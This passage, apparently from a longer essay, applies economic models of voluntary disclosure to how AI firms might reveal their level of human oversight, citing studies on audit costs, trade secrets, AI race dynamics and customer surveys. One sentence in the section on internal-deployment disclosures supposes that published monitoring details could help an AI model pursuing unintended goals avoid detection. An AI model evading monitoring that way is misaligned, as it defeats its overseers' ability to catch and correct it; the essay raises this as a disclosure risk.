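Most of this work costs the same whatever the firm's level. An auditor who samples 1,000 decisions does the same amount of counting whether 90 or 900 of them carry approvals. The effect of a cost depends on whether it is flat or proportional to the firm's value. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that full unraveling is a possible outcome whenever no firm's cost exceeds its value, if the worst firm's value is zero. If proof cost a fifth of a firm's value, a firm at level x would net 0.8x by revealing, compared with x/2 as the best firm in the silent pool, so every firm above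 zero would reveal. With a flat $10 cost, a firm at level 5 would lose money by proving its level.

In an extension of their theorem, a firm too weak to afford the audit could publicly spend exactly what it is worth on something that proves nothing, such as advertising. A firm at level 5 spends $5, buyers infer its level from the amount and pay it $5, and no firm gains by spending a different sum. Buyers can then identify every firm's level. But the weak firms end up with nothing, and Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that managers would settle on this outcome. The standard test they apply for choosing among equilibria always selects one in which some firms stay silent, if one exists.

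Bertomeu and colleagues also show that the cost of revealing may not stop unraveling when very bad firms are unusually common. In their example, firms below any low threshold are on average one unit worse than the threshold. The best silent firm therefore always gains one unit by revealing, so a smaller cost never stops the unraveling. This could apply to human oversight if buyers thought that a silent supplier might expose them to ruinous losses, as a hospital might if an unsupervised AI could be prescribing its drugs.

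The firm also has some control over which evidence exists. Jiang's hedge fund manager could hide the beginning of his record. Lou's preliminary draft, *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023), covers the opposite case, in which the sender must show everything from the start but can hide whatever came after a chosen point. In Lou's example, a professor who wants a pay rise has to convince a dean that his research is good. If he passes a lenient test, the dean discounts it, because the professor could have taken a harder one afterwards and hidden a failure. He does better by starting with a stricter test, which bad research passes with probability 1/16 rather than 3/8. For an AI firm, this suggests that catching 85 out of 100 subtle planted errors would persuade clients more than a longer run of easy tests that the firm could end at a convenient moment.

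Firms are more likely to choose simple tests, though. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) found that when sellers choose what information to generate, pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. From a label such as "human-reviewed", a buyer would learn that the firm had reached some standard, but not whether it reviews 60% or 95% of decisions.

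### Costs that outsiders cannot see

An audit also costs some firms more than others. One firm may keep all its approvals in a single system while another has them scattered across emails and spreadsheets, and customers can't tell which firm is which. Bertomeu and colleagues study this situation, in which only the firm knows its own cost of disclosure. Both threshold models are special cases of theirs. If every firm has the same cost, the result is the model of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If the cost is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's model, where an infinite cost represents a firm that can't prove its level because it has never measured it.

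Fewer firms may reveal their level when buyers don't know what proof would cost each firm. Suppose half the firms can prove their level for $10 and the other half need $50, so the average cost is $30. If every firm's cost were $30, firms above level 60 would reveal, which is 40% of them. With the mixed costs, buyers pay a silent firm about $36. Firms with the $10 audit then reveal only above level 46, and firms with the $50 audit only above 86, so 34% of all firms reveal. If every firm had the $10 audit, the threshold would be 20, and a firm at level 40 would reveal. With mixed costs, a firm at that level whose tidy records qualify it for the $10 audit can stay silent, because buyers think it might be a careful firm with untidy records.

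Bertomeu and colleagues prove a similar result for costs that are normally distributed and unrelated to the firm's quality. More uncertainty about costs makes disclosure less likely if the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is already large. A standard format for review logs might therefore increase disclosure both by lowering the average cost of an audit and by making costs more alike.

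They also tested the model on 19,060 yearly observations of whether companies' managers issued earnings forecasts. Managers often published bad news, which a single threshold can't explain. The estimated cost of disclosure averaged 1.8 standard deviations of the gap between actual earnings and analysts' forecasts, and the costs themselves had a standard deviation of 4.0 in the same units. They assume costs are normally distributed, which implies that about a third were negative, so those managers had some other reason to disclose, such as fear of a lawsuit. The estimate also assumes that costs are unrelated to the news itself, and without that assumption the data are consistent with more than one answer. Earnings forecasts are also very different from review statistics. Still, the result is a reason to expect that some firms with poor oversight would disclose it and some with good oversight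 would not.

### When a certificate goes out of date

An audit covers a fixed period, and a firm's oversight can change the day after that period ends. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, study information that was accurate when collected but has since aged. In their main example, a quantity drifts at random but tends to return to its long-run average, keeping 80% of its distance from that average each period. If oversight behaved this way with quarterly periods and an average of 50, buyers should expect a firm with an attested level of 90 to be at 82 after one quarter, 66 after a year and 57 after two years. The 80% is illustrative, not an estimate for AI firms, but the example shows how the premium for a one-off attestation could disappear even if nobody lied.

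Shrestha and colleagues then ask who would pay to prove that their information is recent. The hidden fact in their model is the information's age, not the firm's quality. Firms with fresh information pay for a certificate, and those with old information stay silent. The incentive to certify weakens as everyone's information gets older. On a scale where 1 is the uncertainty left when information is too old to be useful, customers value one-period-old information 0.38 more than three-period-old information, but four-period-old information only 0.10 more than six-period-old. A certificate that costs 0.20 is worth buying only in the first case. They prove that if information can be arbitrarily old, any positive certification cost rules out full disclosure.

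Measuring more often leads to more disclosure, although each certificate loses its value sooner. With a certificate cost of 0.10, if updates arrive every ten periods on average, information up to four periods old is worth certifying, and 41% of firms with information certify. If updates arrive every two periods, only information up to two or three periods old is worth certifying, but about 90% certify. A buyer looking at an AI firm's certificate should therefore check its date and be suspicious if it has none.

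This pattern depends on the quantity tending to return to its average. Shrestha and colleagues note that if it drifts without doing so, the value of being two periods fresher stays the same however old the information is. Human oversight could also follow a trend. If the number of decisions a firm's AI makes grows by 5% a month and its reviewers check as many as before, a review share of 90% falls to 50% within a year. An old attestation would then predictably overstate the firm's oversight, and buyers who knew the growth rate could correct for it.

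The model assumes that the timing of each observation is independent of the state it records. A firm that knows its audit date can violate this assumption by bringing in extra reviewers for the week and dismissing them afterwards. If review costs 60 cents a point, a firm that has just proved full review saves $60 a month by letting its reviewers go, and it still collects its $100 premium until the next audit. Buyers who expect this would pay nothing for the certificate, even if it was accurate on the day of the audit.

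Unannounced inspections would make the certificate worth something again. If a firm that fails one has to repay a year's premiums ($1,200), dismissing the reviewers becomes unprofitable once the chance of an inspection in any month is above one in twenty. The auditor would need access to the firm's logs at any time, which is a much larger concession than a yearly visit and would add to the cost of proof.

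## Trade secrets and what rivals would learn

An auditor with constant access to a firm's logs would see much more than the share of the AI's work that people review, including how the firm divides its work between people and machines. A firm might therefore refuse even a free audit, because rivals or other outsiders could use what it disclosed. The resulting loss is called a proprietary cost.

A proprietary cost depends on what a firm reveals and who can use it, while a verification cost is roughly the same whatever the audit finds. A supplier can lose little by explaining to a hospital how its reviewers catch errors, but the same explanation could help a competitor win the hospital's next contract. Cheaper audits wouldn't remove that risk. Part of what a firm loses to an imitator goes to the imitator and its customers, whereas an auditor's hours are used up. If rivals copied a better way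 of catching AI errors, the public would be safer, but firms that expected copying would have less reason to invent such methods.

A firm with poor oversight methods has nothing that rivals want to copy, so the firm with the best oversight to report can lose the most to rivals by disclosing it.

### How the best firm ends up with the worst

Suppose buyers would pay four firms $80, $60, $10 and $0 if they knew everything about each firm's oversight. The $80 firm has an unusual method for choosing which AI decisions people should check, and the firm can't prove its value without showing how the method works. Rivals would copy the method, which would cost the firm $60. The other three firms can prove their value for free.

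| Firm | What it keeps if it reveals | What it gets if silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $20 | $30 | silent |
| $60 | $60 | at most $37.50 | reveals |
| $10 | $10 | $30 | silent |
| $0 | $0 | $30 | silent |

Only the $60 firm reveals, so buyers pay each of the three silent firms $30, the average of $80, $10 and $0. The $80 firm gets $50 less than informed buyers would pay it, and the two worst firms together get $50 more. Buyers can no longer assume that a silent firm is the worst, because the best firm is also silent.

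The same numbers allow another outcome. If buyers assume that any silent firm is worth nothing, the $80 firm would rather reveal and keep $20. The $10 firm would reveal too, so only the $0 firm would stay silent and the buyers' assumption would be correct. Full disclosure is also always a possible outcome in Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, in which a firm's disclosures reach both investors and a hostile competitor, though partial disclosure may be possible too.

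In the four-firm example, the $80 firm always reveals its level of oversight if the proprietary cost of being copied by rivals is below $50. If the cost is between $50 and $80, the firm may or may not reveal its oversight, depending on how suspicious buyers are of firms that stay silent. If the cost is above $80, the firm always stays silent.

### When the audience is a competitor

Competitors can also draw conclusions from silence and act on them. *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) studies an established firm that faces investors and a possible new competitor. Good news raises the firm's share price but attracts the competitor.

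Suppose a firm is worth $100 in a good market and $60 in a bad one. A competitor's entry would cost the firm $45 in either case, and the competitor enters if it thinks the market is more likely good than bad. If outsiders put the chance of a good market at 75%, the competitor enters when the firm stays silent, and investors value the firm at $45. A firm in a bad market does better by proving that the market is bad, because this keeps the competitor out and leaves the firm worth $60. Outsiders can then infer that a silent firm is in a good market.

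If outsiders think there is a 25% chance that the market is good, the competitor stays away and a silent firm is worth $70. Proving that the market is good would attract the competitor and reduce the firm's value to $55, and proving that it is bad would reduce it to $60, so the firm stays silent either way. Darrough and Stoughton find this pattern, with full disclosure when outsiders are optimistic or entry is cheap. The threat of competition can therefore increase disclosure.

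Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, studied rival firms that can make certifiable statements before they compete. They gave conditions under which the firms reveal everything, and examples in which they don't. Roughly, full revelation requires each firm to want its rivals' beliefs to move in the same direction whatever it knows.

For example, suppose two firms sell the same service at a price of $100 minus the total number of units they sell. One firm knows whether AI has cut both firms' cost per unit to $10 or left it at $40. The other thinks the two costs are equally likely. If the informed firm says nothing and its rival draws no conclusion, the informed firm earns about $1,056 when the cost is low and $306 when it is high. If it proves the cost, it earns $900 when the cost is low and $400 when it is high. So it wants to prove a high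 cost, which makes the rival produce less, and to hide a low one. A rival who understands this will take silence as a sign of low cost.

*Voluntary disclosure under imperfect competition* reports laboratory experiments with markets of this kind. Participants who learned about an industry-wide cost tended to disclose bad news and withhold good news, and their competitors adjusted production accordingly. The pattern did not appear when the cost was specific to one firm.

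A firm that finds its AI works well with few reviewers would rather rivals didn't know, since they can use similar AI and cut their own costs by dismissing reviewers too. A firm that finds its AI needs heavy review would be happy to tell them. Rivals would then take silence as a sign of little human review, much as sceptical customers do, but they would see it as an opportunity to save money rather than as a risk.

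### What happened when trade-secret protection changed

Many firms depend on secrecy. When Wesley Cohen and colleagues surveyed American research laboratories in 1994, those in the communication equipment industry reported that patents effectively protected 26% of their products, secrecy 47%, and a head start over competitors 66%. Competitors use what firms publish. *Did Public Firms' Financial Reporting Affect U.S. Manufacturing?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes evidence that information from and about listed American companies helped foreign competitors enter their markets.

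It is harder to show that firms stay silent for this reason. Outsiders can't observe proprietary costs, and a manager who hides a division's profits may want to keep them from competitors or may want to avoid awkward questions from shareholders. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018) addressed this problem in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* by studying a legal change. Since the 1970s, courts in some US states have adopted the "inevitable disclosure doctrine", which lets a firm stop an employee who knows its trade secrets from working for a competitor. States adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare firms in states that had adopted it with firms in states that had not.

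They looked at whether firms named their customers, because every firm knows who its customers are and the names matter more to competitors than to investors. Their data covered more than 28,000 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) from 1994 to 2010. After a state adopted the doctrine, its firms were better protected but named their customers less often. Zhang explained to Rebecca Tan, who writes for Singapore Management University, that competitors who can't hire away employees rely more on public disclosures, which makes those disclosures more dangerous to the firm. The effect was stronger where new competitors threatened to enter, and among firms that depended less on outside finance. An AI developer that constantly needs to raise money may therefore be more open than one that funds itself.

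Firms that keep more secrets may still publish a lot. Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, measured firms' reliance on trade secrets from their annual reports and later lawsuits, and also used the state-by-state adoption of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Firms that came to rely more on secrecy disclosed less proprietary information and more nonproprietary information, and became less transparent overall. An increase in the number of AI policy documents a developer publishes would therefore be poor evidence that it is open about its oversight.

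Kim, Su and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Trade Secrets Law on Stock Price Synchronicity*, also found that firms disclosed less about their customers and products after their state recognised the inevitable disclosure doctrine. But Li and Li (2020), in *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward-looking financial information*, found that managers issued earnings forecasts more often and looked further ahead. This effect appeared among firms with large market shares but not among those with the smallest.

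Li and Li's explanation is that a competitor who learns that demand for soft drinks will rise still needs the recipe, and the doctrine made the recipe harder to get. The two sets of findings are compatible if a customer's name is valuable to a competitor on its own but a forecast is valuable only in combination with other secrets. Whether trade secrecy is a good reason for a firm to withhold its oversight level depends on whether that level is more like a customer's name or a forecast.

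### Could a rival copy a review share?

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose disclosures about the AI models that developers use for their own sensitive work, such as AI research, and consider what each disclosure might give away. Figures on computing power could expose a developer's research strategy. Saying where in training it uses AI could show competitors a use they hadn't thought of. Details of its monitoring could help attackers, or an AI model pursuing unintended goals, avoid detection.

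A developer could also attract scrutiny by revealing that its AI works with little human oversight. Unlike the other risks, this one would take away only the benefit the developer gets from outsiders not knowing. If fear of scrutiny counted as a proprietary cost, every firm with bad news would have a proprietary cost of disclosing it.

For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a high-level summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence. Developers could also publish some facts after a delay. In the four-firm example, this would work if an auditor could study the $80 firm's method in private and publish only its value. If the remaining risk of copying cost the firm $10 instead of $60, it would keep $70 by revealing, so it would choose to reveal. Buyers would then pay silent firms only $5, and the $10 firm would reveal too.

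If only a regulator saw the auditor's conclusion, unraveling would not start, because buyers would still pay $30 to a firm that disclosed nothing. A public summary would not help either if it were so vague that every firm could truthfully publish it. A reviewer bound by confidentiality may also have to leave out the evidence that readers most need, as METR did in its public review of Anthropic.

Charnock and colleagues prioritize four disclosures because they offer large benefits with little downside for developers. One is the share of changes to the training pipeline (the software and data that produce new models) that a human expert reviews, together with the review methods. They see "minimal cost" in describing the scale and methods of review. But they suggest that the share might belong in private reports because it could reveal gaps in oversight, which is again a worry about embarrassment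 rather than copying.

Suppose a developer publishes that people reviewed 38% of last quarter's changes. That percentage gives a competitor nothing to copy, because it doesn't reveal which changes people reviewed, how the developer chose them or what tools the reviewers used. Like an earnings forecast, it gives rivals a summary rather than a specific detail such as a customer's name.

The share of code changes that humans review reveals more when combined with other facts. For example, a competitor might estimate from staff profiles that 200 engineers each review 20 changes a week. If those 4,000 changes are 38% of the total, the developer makes about 10,500 changes a week. If the share falls to 19% next quarter while the same staff review at the same pace, the total has doubled to about 21,000. The competitor would then know roughly how fast the developer's output is growing.

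Publishing a range of 25% to 50% would make this calculation less useful, since the total could be anywhere from 8,000 to 16,000. But customers could no longer tell a firm that reviews 26% of its changes from one that reviews 49%. The catch rate on planted errors would reveal less to competitors, since it doesn't depend on the number of changes. A list of the errors reviewers missed could help an attacker, but the percentage alone would not.

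Firms therefore have a weak trade-secret argument for withholding a catch rate and only a slightly better one for withholding a review share, though robotaxi companies have claimed that comparable figures are confidential business information. The argument is stronger for withholding the reasoning behind a figure. To convince a sceptical customer that its 38% review share is well chosen, a developer would have to explain how it decides which changes people should see, and a competitor could copy that method.

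### Racing on better information

A figure that nobody can copy may still change how competitors behave. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who see a competitor suddenly devote more computing power to automated research might rush to do the same. They also warn that a developer could point to competitors with weaker internal controls to justify leaving its own as they are. They still consider the risk of a faster race minimal, because they think greater transparency would give regulators and third parties better oversight. Better oversight could outweigh the harm from a faster race, but it is no reason to expect that competitors won't speed up.

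*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how information affects a race to build AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of disaster is one minus the winner's safety. In the model, the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

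A two-team version shows why. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, because the benefit of any more safety would be outweighed by the lower chance of winning. The probability of disaster is then 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader can't set its safety level higher than its lead without risking defeat. With a lead of 0.2, any safety above 0.2 would let the other team win by taking no precautions. The average lead is one third, so the average probability of disaster rises to 67%.

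Public information does not make every race more dangerous. A team that learns it is ahead by more than 0.5 will be more careful than if it hadn't known, though this happens in only a quarter of races. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager concluded, more conditionally than Armstrong and his co-authors, that knowing rivals' capabilities can reduce risk in some circumstances and increase it in others.

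These models are about knowing a rival's capability, whereas an oversight level is mainly a choice about safety. In the earlier example of two firms deciding whether to keep their reviewers, proof that the rival had kept its own could persuade a firm to do the same. But if a rival's review share halves while its staff stays the same, competitors may infer that it is both less careful and moving faster, and each is a reason to cut their own review. The rate at which a rival's reviewers catch planted errors would show how careful it is but reveal little about its speed, so disclosing that rate is less likely to accelerate a race.

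### Publishing only if rivals do

Firms that would lose by publishing their oversight levels alone might gain if they all published. Suppose publishing earns a firm $20 from customers but costs it $30 because of what its rival learns, and seeing the rival's figures is worth $15. A firm that publishes alone loses $10, while if both publish, each gains $5. But whatever its rival does, each firm is $10 better off staying silent, so neither publishes.

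The firms could avoid this problem by giving their figures to an auditor who releases them only after both firms have submitted. A firm that submits then gains $5 if its rival also submits and loses nothing if the rival doesn't. The offer to publish must be binding, because a firm with poor oversight can safely promise to match its rival if it expects the rival to refuse.

Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, found that competing firms would commit in advance to share information in some markets, such as those where they choose how much to produce and have private information about their costs. Once each firm knows its own information, their incentives differ. Developers would therefore find it easier to agree to share their review figures before they had counted their reviews. A developer that already knew it reviewed only 5% of its changes would have a reason to delay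 signing.

Agreements among many firms are also prone to free-riding. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models firms that disclose voluntarily to avoid stricter rules. The firms mostly disclose just enough to deter regulation, and in many cases this works only if some disclose more than others, so each would prefer that another firm disclosed more. Suppose an auditor collected oversight figures from six AI developers. If it waited for all six before releasing them, any one developer could block the release. If it released them once four had submitted, the other two would see their rivals' figures without revealing their own, and would benefit unless customers held their silence against them.

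## Customers who prefer speed and audiences who disagree

Even if AI developers agreed to publish their oversight figures together, each would have to guess whether its customers would welcome a high figure. The buyers in the earlier examples all paid more for more review, but real buyers might all prefer less, or some might want more and others less.

### When every customer wants speed

The same five firms, whose people review 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of decisions, might instead face buyers who want quick answers and pay $1 for each percentage point of decisions that nobody reviews. If all five stay silent, buyers again pay each $50. Firm 0 can get $100 by proving that it has no reviewers, and firm 25 can get $75, so both reveal. The price buyers pay silent firms then falls as before, until only firm 100 stays silent and buyers pay it nothing.

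When buyers prefer speed, they still learn every firm's level of oversight, but disclosure now rewards firms for removing human reviewers. If each point of review again costs 60 cents, firm 100 saves $60 by dismissing its reviewers, and if levels are public it can also charge $100 more. Disclosure protected reviewers when buyers valued them, but here it raises the firm's gain from dismissing them from $60 to $160.

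Buyers might also agree that some review is good but that too much is slow. Suppose they pay $100 to a firm that reviews half its decisions, and $1 less for each percentage point above or below that. If every firm is silent, buyers pay the average, $70. Firm 50 can get $100 by revealing, and firms 25 and 75 can get $75, so all three reveal. Firms 0 and 100 stay silent, and buyers pay each of them $50 without finding out which is which. Buyers lose nothing, since they value the two firms equally, but a regulator would care a great deal about the difference.

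### Firms that can't predict the buyer

*Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) studies firms that don't know what their audience wants. Suppose review is scored from 0 to 100. Half of all buyers are careful and pay $1 for each point of review, while the other half are hurried and pay $1 for each point below 100. A firm bidding for a single contract doesn't know which kind of buyer it faces. If a fully reviewed firm proves its level, it gets $100 from a careful buyer and nothing from a hurried one. If it stays silent along with everyone else, buyers expect a level of 50, so either kind pays about $50. Both choices bring in $50 on average, but silence removes the risk.

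Economists model a dislike of gambling with a utility function in which each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. A common choice is the square root. If the fully reviewed firm reveals, it gets either $100, for a satisfaction of 10, or nothing, for a satisfaction of 0, which averages 5. If it keeps quiet, it gets $50, for a satisfaction of about 7.07, so silence is the better choice. A fully automated firm faces the same gamble with the buyers swapped, so it keeps quiet too.

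In Bond and Zeng's model, firms with middling levels do disclose. The example gives the same result if buyers also dislike uncertainty and pay a silent firm $5 less. The silent firm then receives $45, which gives it a satisfaction of 6.71.

| Share reviewed | Careful buyer pays | Hurried buyer pays | Average satisfaction from revealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $0 | 5.00 | silent |
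| 90% | $90 | $10 | 6.32 | silent |
| 75% | $75 | $25 | 6.83 | reveals |
| 50% | $50 | $50 | 7.07 | reveals |
| 25% | $25 | $75 | 6.83 | reveals |
| 10% | $10 | $90 | 6.32 | silent |
| 0% | $0 | $100 | 5.00 | silent |

Firms below 20% and above 80% stay silent, so buyers can correctly infer that a silent firm is at one extreme. But a careful buyer who treats silence as a sign of carelessness will be wrong about half the time. If buyers paid silent firms $10 less, only firms below 10% and above 90% would stay silent, and at $25 every firm would do at least as well by revealing. Bond and Zeng find more generally that disclosure increases with the audience's risk aversion and decreases with the firms'.

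Firms stay silent only if they dislike risk and are quite unsure of their audience. If they cared only about average income, revealing would be worth $50 at every level of oversight, and they would all reveal if buyers paid even slightly less for silence. If all the other firms are silent and buyers pay $50 for silence, a fully reviewed firm will reveal once it thinks the chance of a careful buyer is above about 71%, because 0.71 times 10 is more than 7.07.

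A supplier with thousands of small customers has much less to fear, since it can be fairly sure that about half of them will be careful. It may even reveal its level of oversight because that level is extreme. Suppose each customer costs $20 to serve and the firm must charge everyone the same price. If a firm that reviews every decision reveals this, it can charge the careful half $100 and earn an average of $40 per potential customer. If it stays silent, it can charge everyone $50 and earn $30. A firm that reviews 75% of decisions would earn only $27.50 by revealing, so it stays silent. Firms that review more than 80% or less than 20% of decisions now reveal and the rest don't, which is the opposite of the pattern in the table. As Celik (2014) recounts in *Information Unraveling Revisited*, Johnson and Myatt similarly concluded in 2006 that a seller often does best either by serving a niche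 at a high price or by serving a mass market at a lower one. Bond and Zeng's argument therefore seems to suit a firm bidding for a few large contracts better than one selling a consumer app.

Bond and Zeng's empirical support is thin. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog cites one study in which top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings and middling schools the most likely, and another in which the highest-rated restaurants didn't display their hygiene ratings. But nearly everyone prefers a higher-ranked school and a cleaner kitchen, so differing tastes are an odd explanation. The best schools may assume that applicants already know their rank. The restaurant study's title refers to "countersignaling", the idea that the best can show confidence by not trying to prove their quality.

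Bond and Zeng also say that their model explains why firms disclose less when rules require any disclosure to be fully public. For example, if a firm could learn what each client wanted before answering its questions, suppliers to a careful client would reveal their oversight starting with those that keep the most, and suppliers to a hurried client starting with those that keep the least. If whatever a firm tells one client must reach all of them, it again has to gamble on how its audience will react.

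### Vague claims that please more people

Bond and Zeng's firms either prove their level or say nothing. Celik's seller can also make vague statements, as long as they are true. His product has a position x on a line from 0 to 1, and only the buyer knows her favourite position θ, which is 0.5 on average. She will pay up to v − t(θ − x)², where v is the value of a perfect match and t measures how much she dislikes mismatches.

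Celik found that buyers always learn how far the product is from the average taste, but not always on which side. Suppose the average taste is 0.5 and the product is at 0.3. If the seller says that it is between 0.3 and 0.7, the buyer concludes that it is at either 0.3 or 0.7, since a seller with a product closer to 0.5 would have named a narrower range. By the same reasoning, if an AI firm said that people review "between 30% and 70%" of its decisions, the true figure would be 30% or 70%.

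A firm can earn more from a vague claim when buyers' tastes are mild. Suppose one buyer prefers 30% review and another prefers 70%, and each would pay $100 for a perfect match. If t is $100, a buyer who gets the other's favourite level loses $16. A firm that proves it reviews 70% could therefore sell to both at $84, for $168 in total. If it says "30% or 70%", each buyer expects to lose $8, and the firm can sell to both at $92, for $184. If tastes are stronger and t is $1,000, the vague claim is worth only $20 to each buyer, so the firm would earn more by proving its level and selling to one of them for $100. Suppliers of hospital software might therefore give exact figures while suppliers of shopping assistants say something like "human-supervised".

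In Celik's model, sellers still reveal quality because all buyers want more of it. An AI firm might therefore prove its error rate but stay vague about how many people it needs to achieve it. That would satisfy customers who care only about errors, but not anyone who wants to know whether a person could stop the system. Celik also summarises a 2011 paper by Sun, in which the seller must reveal everything or nothing. When buyers already know that quality is high, fewer sellers reveal the feature on which tastes differ, so the most trusted suppliers might disclose the least about their human reviewers.

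Celik concludes that forcing sellers to be precise is often harmful, because vague claims attract more buyers and this outweighs the benefit of the better matches that precision brings. That calculation includes only the seller and the buyer. When a bank buys loan-screening software, the calculation leaves out the applicants, who may have the most to lose from an unreviewed decision.

Full disclosure is more likely in other models. Koessler and Renault (2012), in *When does a firm disclose product information?*, show that full disclosure is always one possible outcome if buyers' tastes are unrelated to which product the firm has. Celik's vaguer outcome can also be possible, so a lot depends on how buyers interpret a vague claim.

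Competition may encourage or discourage disclosure. *Strategic Information Disclosure* shows that firms with both high-quality and low-quality products may hide their quality even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers compare prices more closely, which forces firms to lower them. But Janssen and Teteryatnikova, in *Horizontal product differentiation*, find that full revelation is always a possible outcome among competitors, and almost always the only one if firms advertise their prices and can also reveal their rivals' features. An AI firm can rarely reveal a rival's level of human oversight, because the logs that would prove it belong to the rival.

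### One statement for investors and regulators

A published audit reaches customers, investors and regulators at once. Investors may like automation because it is cheap to expand, while regulators may want more people involved. This disagreement need not prevent unraveling if the firm knows how much each audience matters. Suppose each point without review adds $2 to the firm's value through investors, and each point with review adds $1 through regulators' goodwill. A fully automated firm is then worth $200 and a fully reviewed one $100, so the most automated firms reveal first. If regulators' goodwill were worth $3 a point, the most heavily reviewed firms would reveal first. Firms have no reason to reveal only if the two audiences exactly offset each other.

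Two audiences can also make an unverifiable statement more believable. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the example of a firm that always wants a high bond rating and low wage demands. If it talks only to the bond raters, it will claim to be doing well whether or not it is, and if it talks only to the union, it will claim to be doing badly, so neither audience should believe it. A public statement to both can be credible because a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

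Suppose an automated AI firm gains $10 million if investors believe it is automated and loses $4 million if regulators do. A heavily reviewed firm that pretended to be automated would gain only $4 million from investors, perhaps because they would soon notice its wage bill, and would lose $10 million of regulators' goodwill. Each firm does $6 million better by telling the truth in public, so both audiences can believe what they hear. If either kind of firm could gain $10 million from investors and lose only $4 million with regulators, both would claim to be automated, and listeners would learn nothing from the claim. An executive's remark about oversight is therefore better evidence when made at a conference attended by both investors and regulators than in a private meeting, but only if a firm would lose more by lying than it would gain.

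Farrell and Gibbons also show why a firm might prefer to remain "inscrutable". In their example, a boss knows which of two employees will be promoted. If he tells them, the loser leaves, but if he says nothing and each thinks the odds are even, both stay. An AI firm would be in the same position if an even chance that it was highly automated were enough for investors to fund it, and an even chance that people reviewed most of its work were enough for its regulator to leave it alone. If it stayed silent, it would be funded and left alone, whereas after an audit either the investors would refuse to fund it or the regulator would intervene.

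### What customers say they want

Whether unraveling starts from the most reviewed or the most automated firm depends on what customers prefer. Most surveys measure whether people want to deal with a human, which is different from whether they think a human should check what an AI does. Someone who dislikes talking to a chatbot may not care who reviews its work, and someone who enjoys the speed may still want a person to look at the result.

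Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Half said that generative AI made customer service easier, and 87% said it was essential that companies using it offer a way to reach a human. That option is close to one part of human oversight, the ability to hand a matter to a person. A customer can therefore want automation and oversight at the same time, but none of the models above allows for this because they place every firm on a single line.

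Surveys disagree on how strongly customers prefer people to AI. Verint, which sells customer-service automation, surveyed 5,000 American consumers in early 2026. Ballard reports in *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1* that 61% preferred a human agent to AI, but 69% of those said they would switch to automated service if it could fully resolve their issue. About 19% of all respondents therefore preferred a human and did not say they would switch. Metrigy, a research company, found that 84.9% of consumers preferred a human agent and that 80.1% still did when assured that either would resolve the issue. AnswerConnect, which sells live call answering, reported in *AI is transforming the customer experience, but what do real customers think* (2026) that 85% of 6,000 people preferred a real person.

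Verint and AnswerConnect each reported results that suit their commercial interests, though the wording of the questions may explain as much of the gap between the surveys. In the square-root example, the fully reviewed firm needed about a 71% chance of meeting a careful buyer, so it would disclose its oversight if it believed Metrigy's figure but not if it believed Verint's. That threshold comes from invented prices, but a real firm deciding what to publish about its reviewers would also have to decide which survey to believe.

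Preferences also differed by age in Verint's survey, where 59% of adults aged 18 to 34 preferred AI, while up to 77% of older groups preferred a human. A bank that serves students and one that serves pensioners could have opposite reasons to publish the same review share. Speed seems to matter to most people whichever they prefer. Chain Store Age reports that 78% of respondents to the same survey put the fastest resolution ahead of their preferred channel.

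People accept automation more readily when little is at stake. SurveyMonkey's *Customer service statistics* reports that 65% would happily use AI to order food and drinks, and 59% to return an item. AnswerConnect's *Human customer service stats* reports that 89% prefer a real person to AI for healthcare, and 87% for law firms. If these answers are a guide, the first firms to reveal their level of human oversight would be the most automated ones in food ordering and those with the most human review in medicine.

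Customers may also come to treat human service as a luxury. Customer Experience Dive reports that more than two-thirds of consumers in a 2026 survey by Medallia expected machines to provide basic service and human service to be a premium feature. Premium suppliers would then have a reason to prove that they employ people, and cheap ones would lose little by saying that they don't.

### What customers do

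People's choices are better evidence than their survey answers, which carry no stakes. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, 400 people described a recent customer-service episode, and the main trade-off was that chatbots were quicker to reach but resolved fewer requests. Suppose a chatbot takes two minutes and solves 60% of problems, while a human takes ten minutes, including the wait. Trying the chatbot first then takes six minutes on average, since 40% of customers need the extra ten, so a customer who cared only about time would always try it. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?* describes online experiments with real incentives in which people used chatbots less often than they would have if they cared only about time. A key reason was that they were reluctant to start with a stage that might fail and pass them on to someone else. They used better chatbots more, so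 a supplier might win customers by proving a high resolution rate without disclosing anything about human review.

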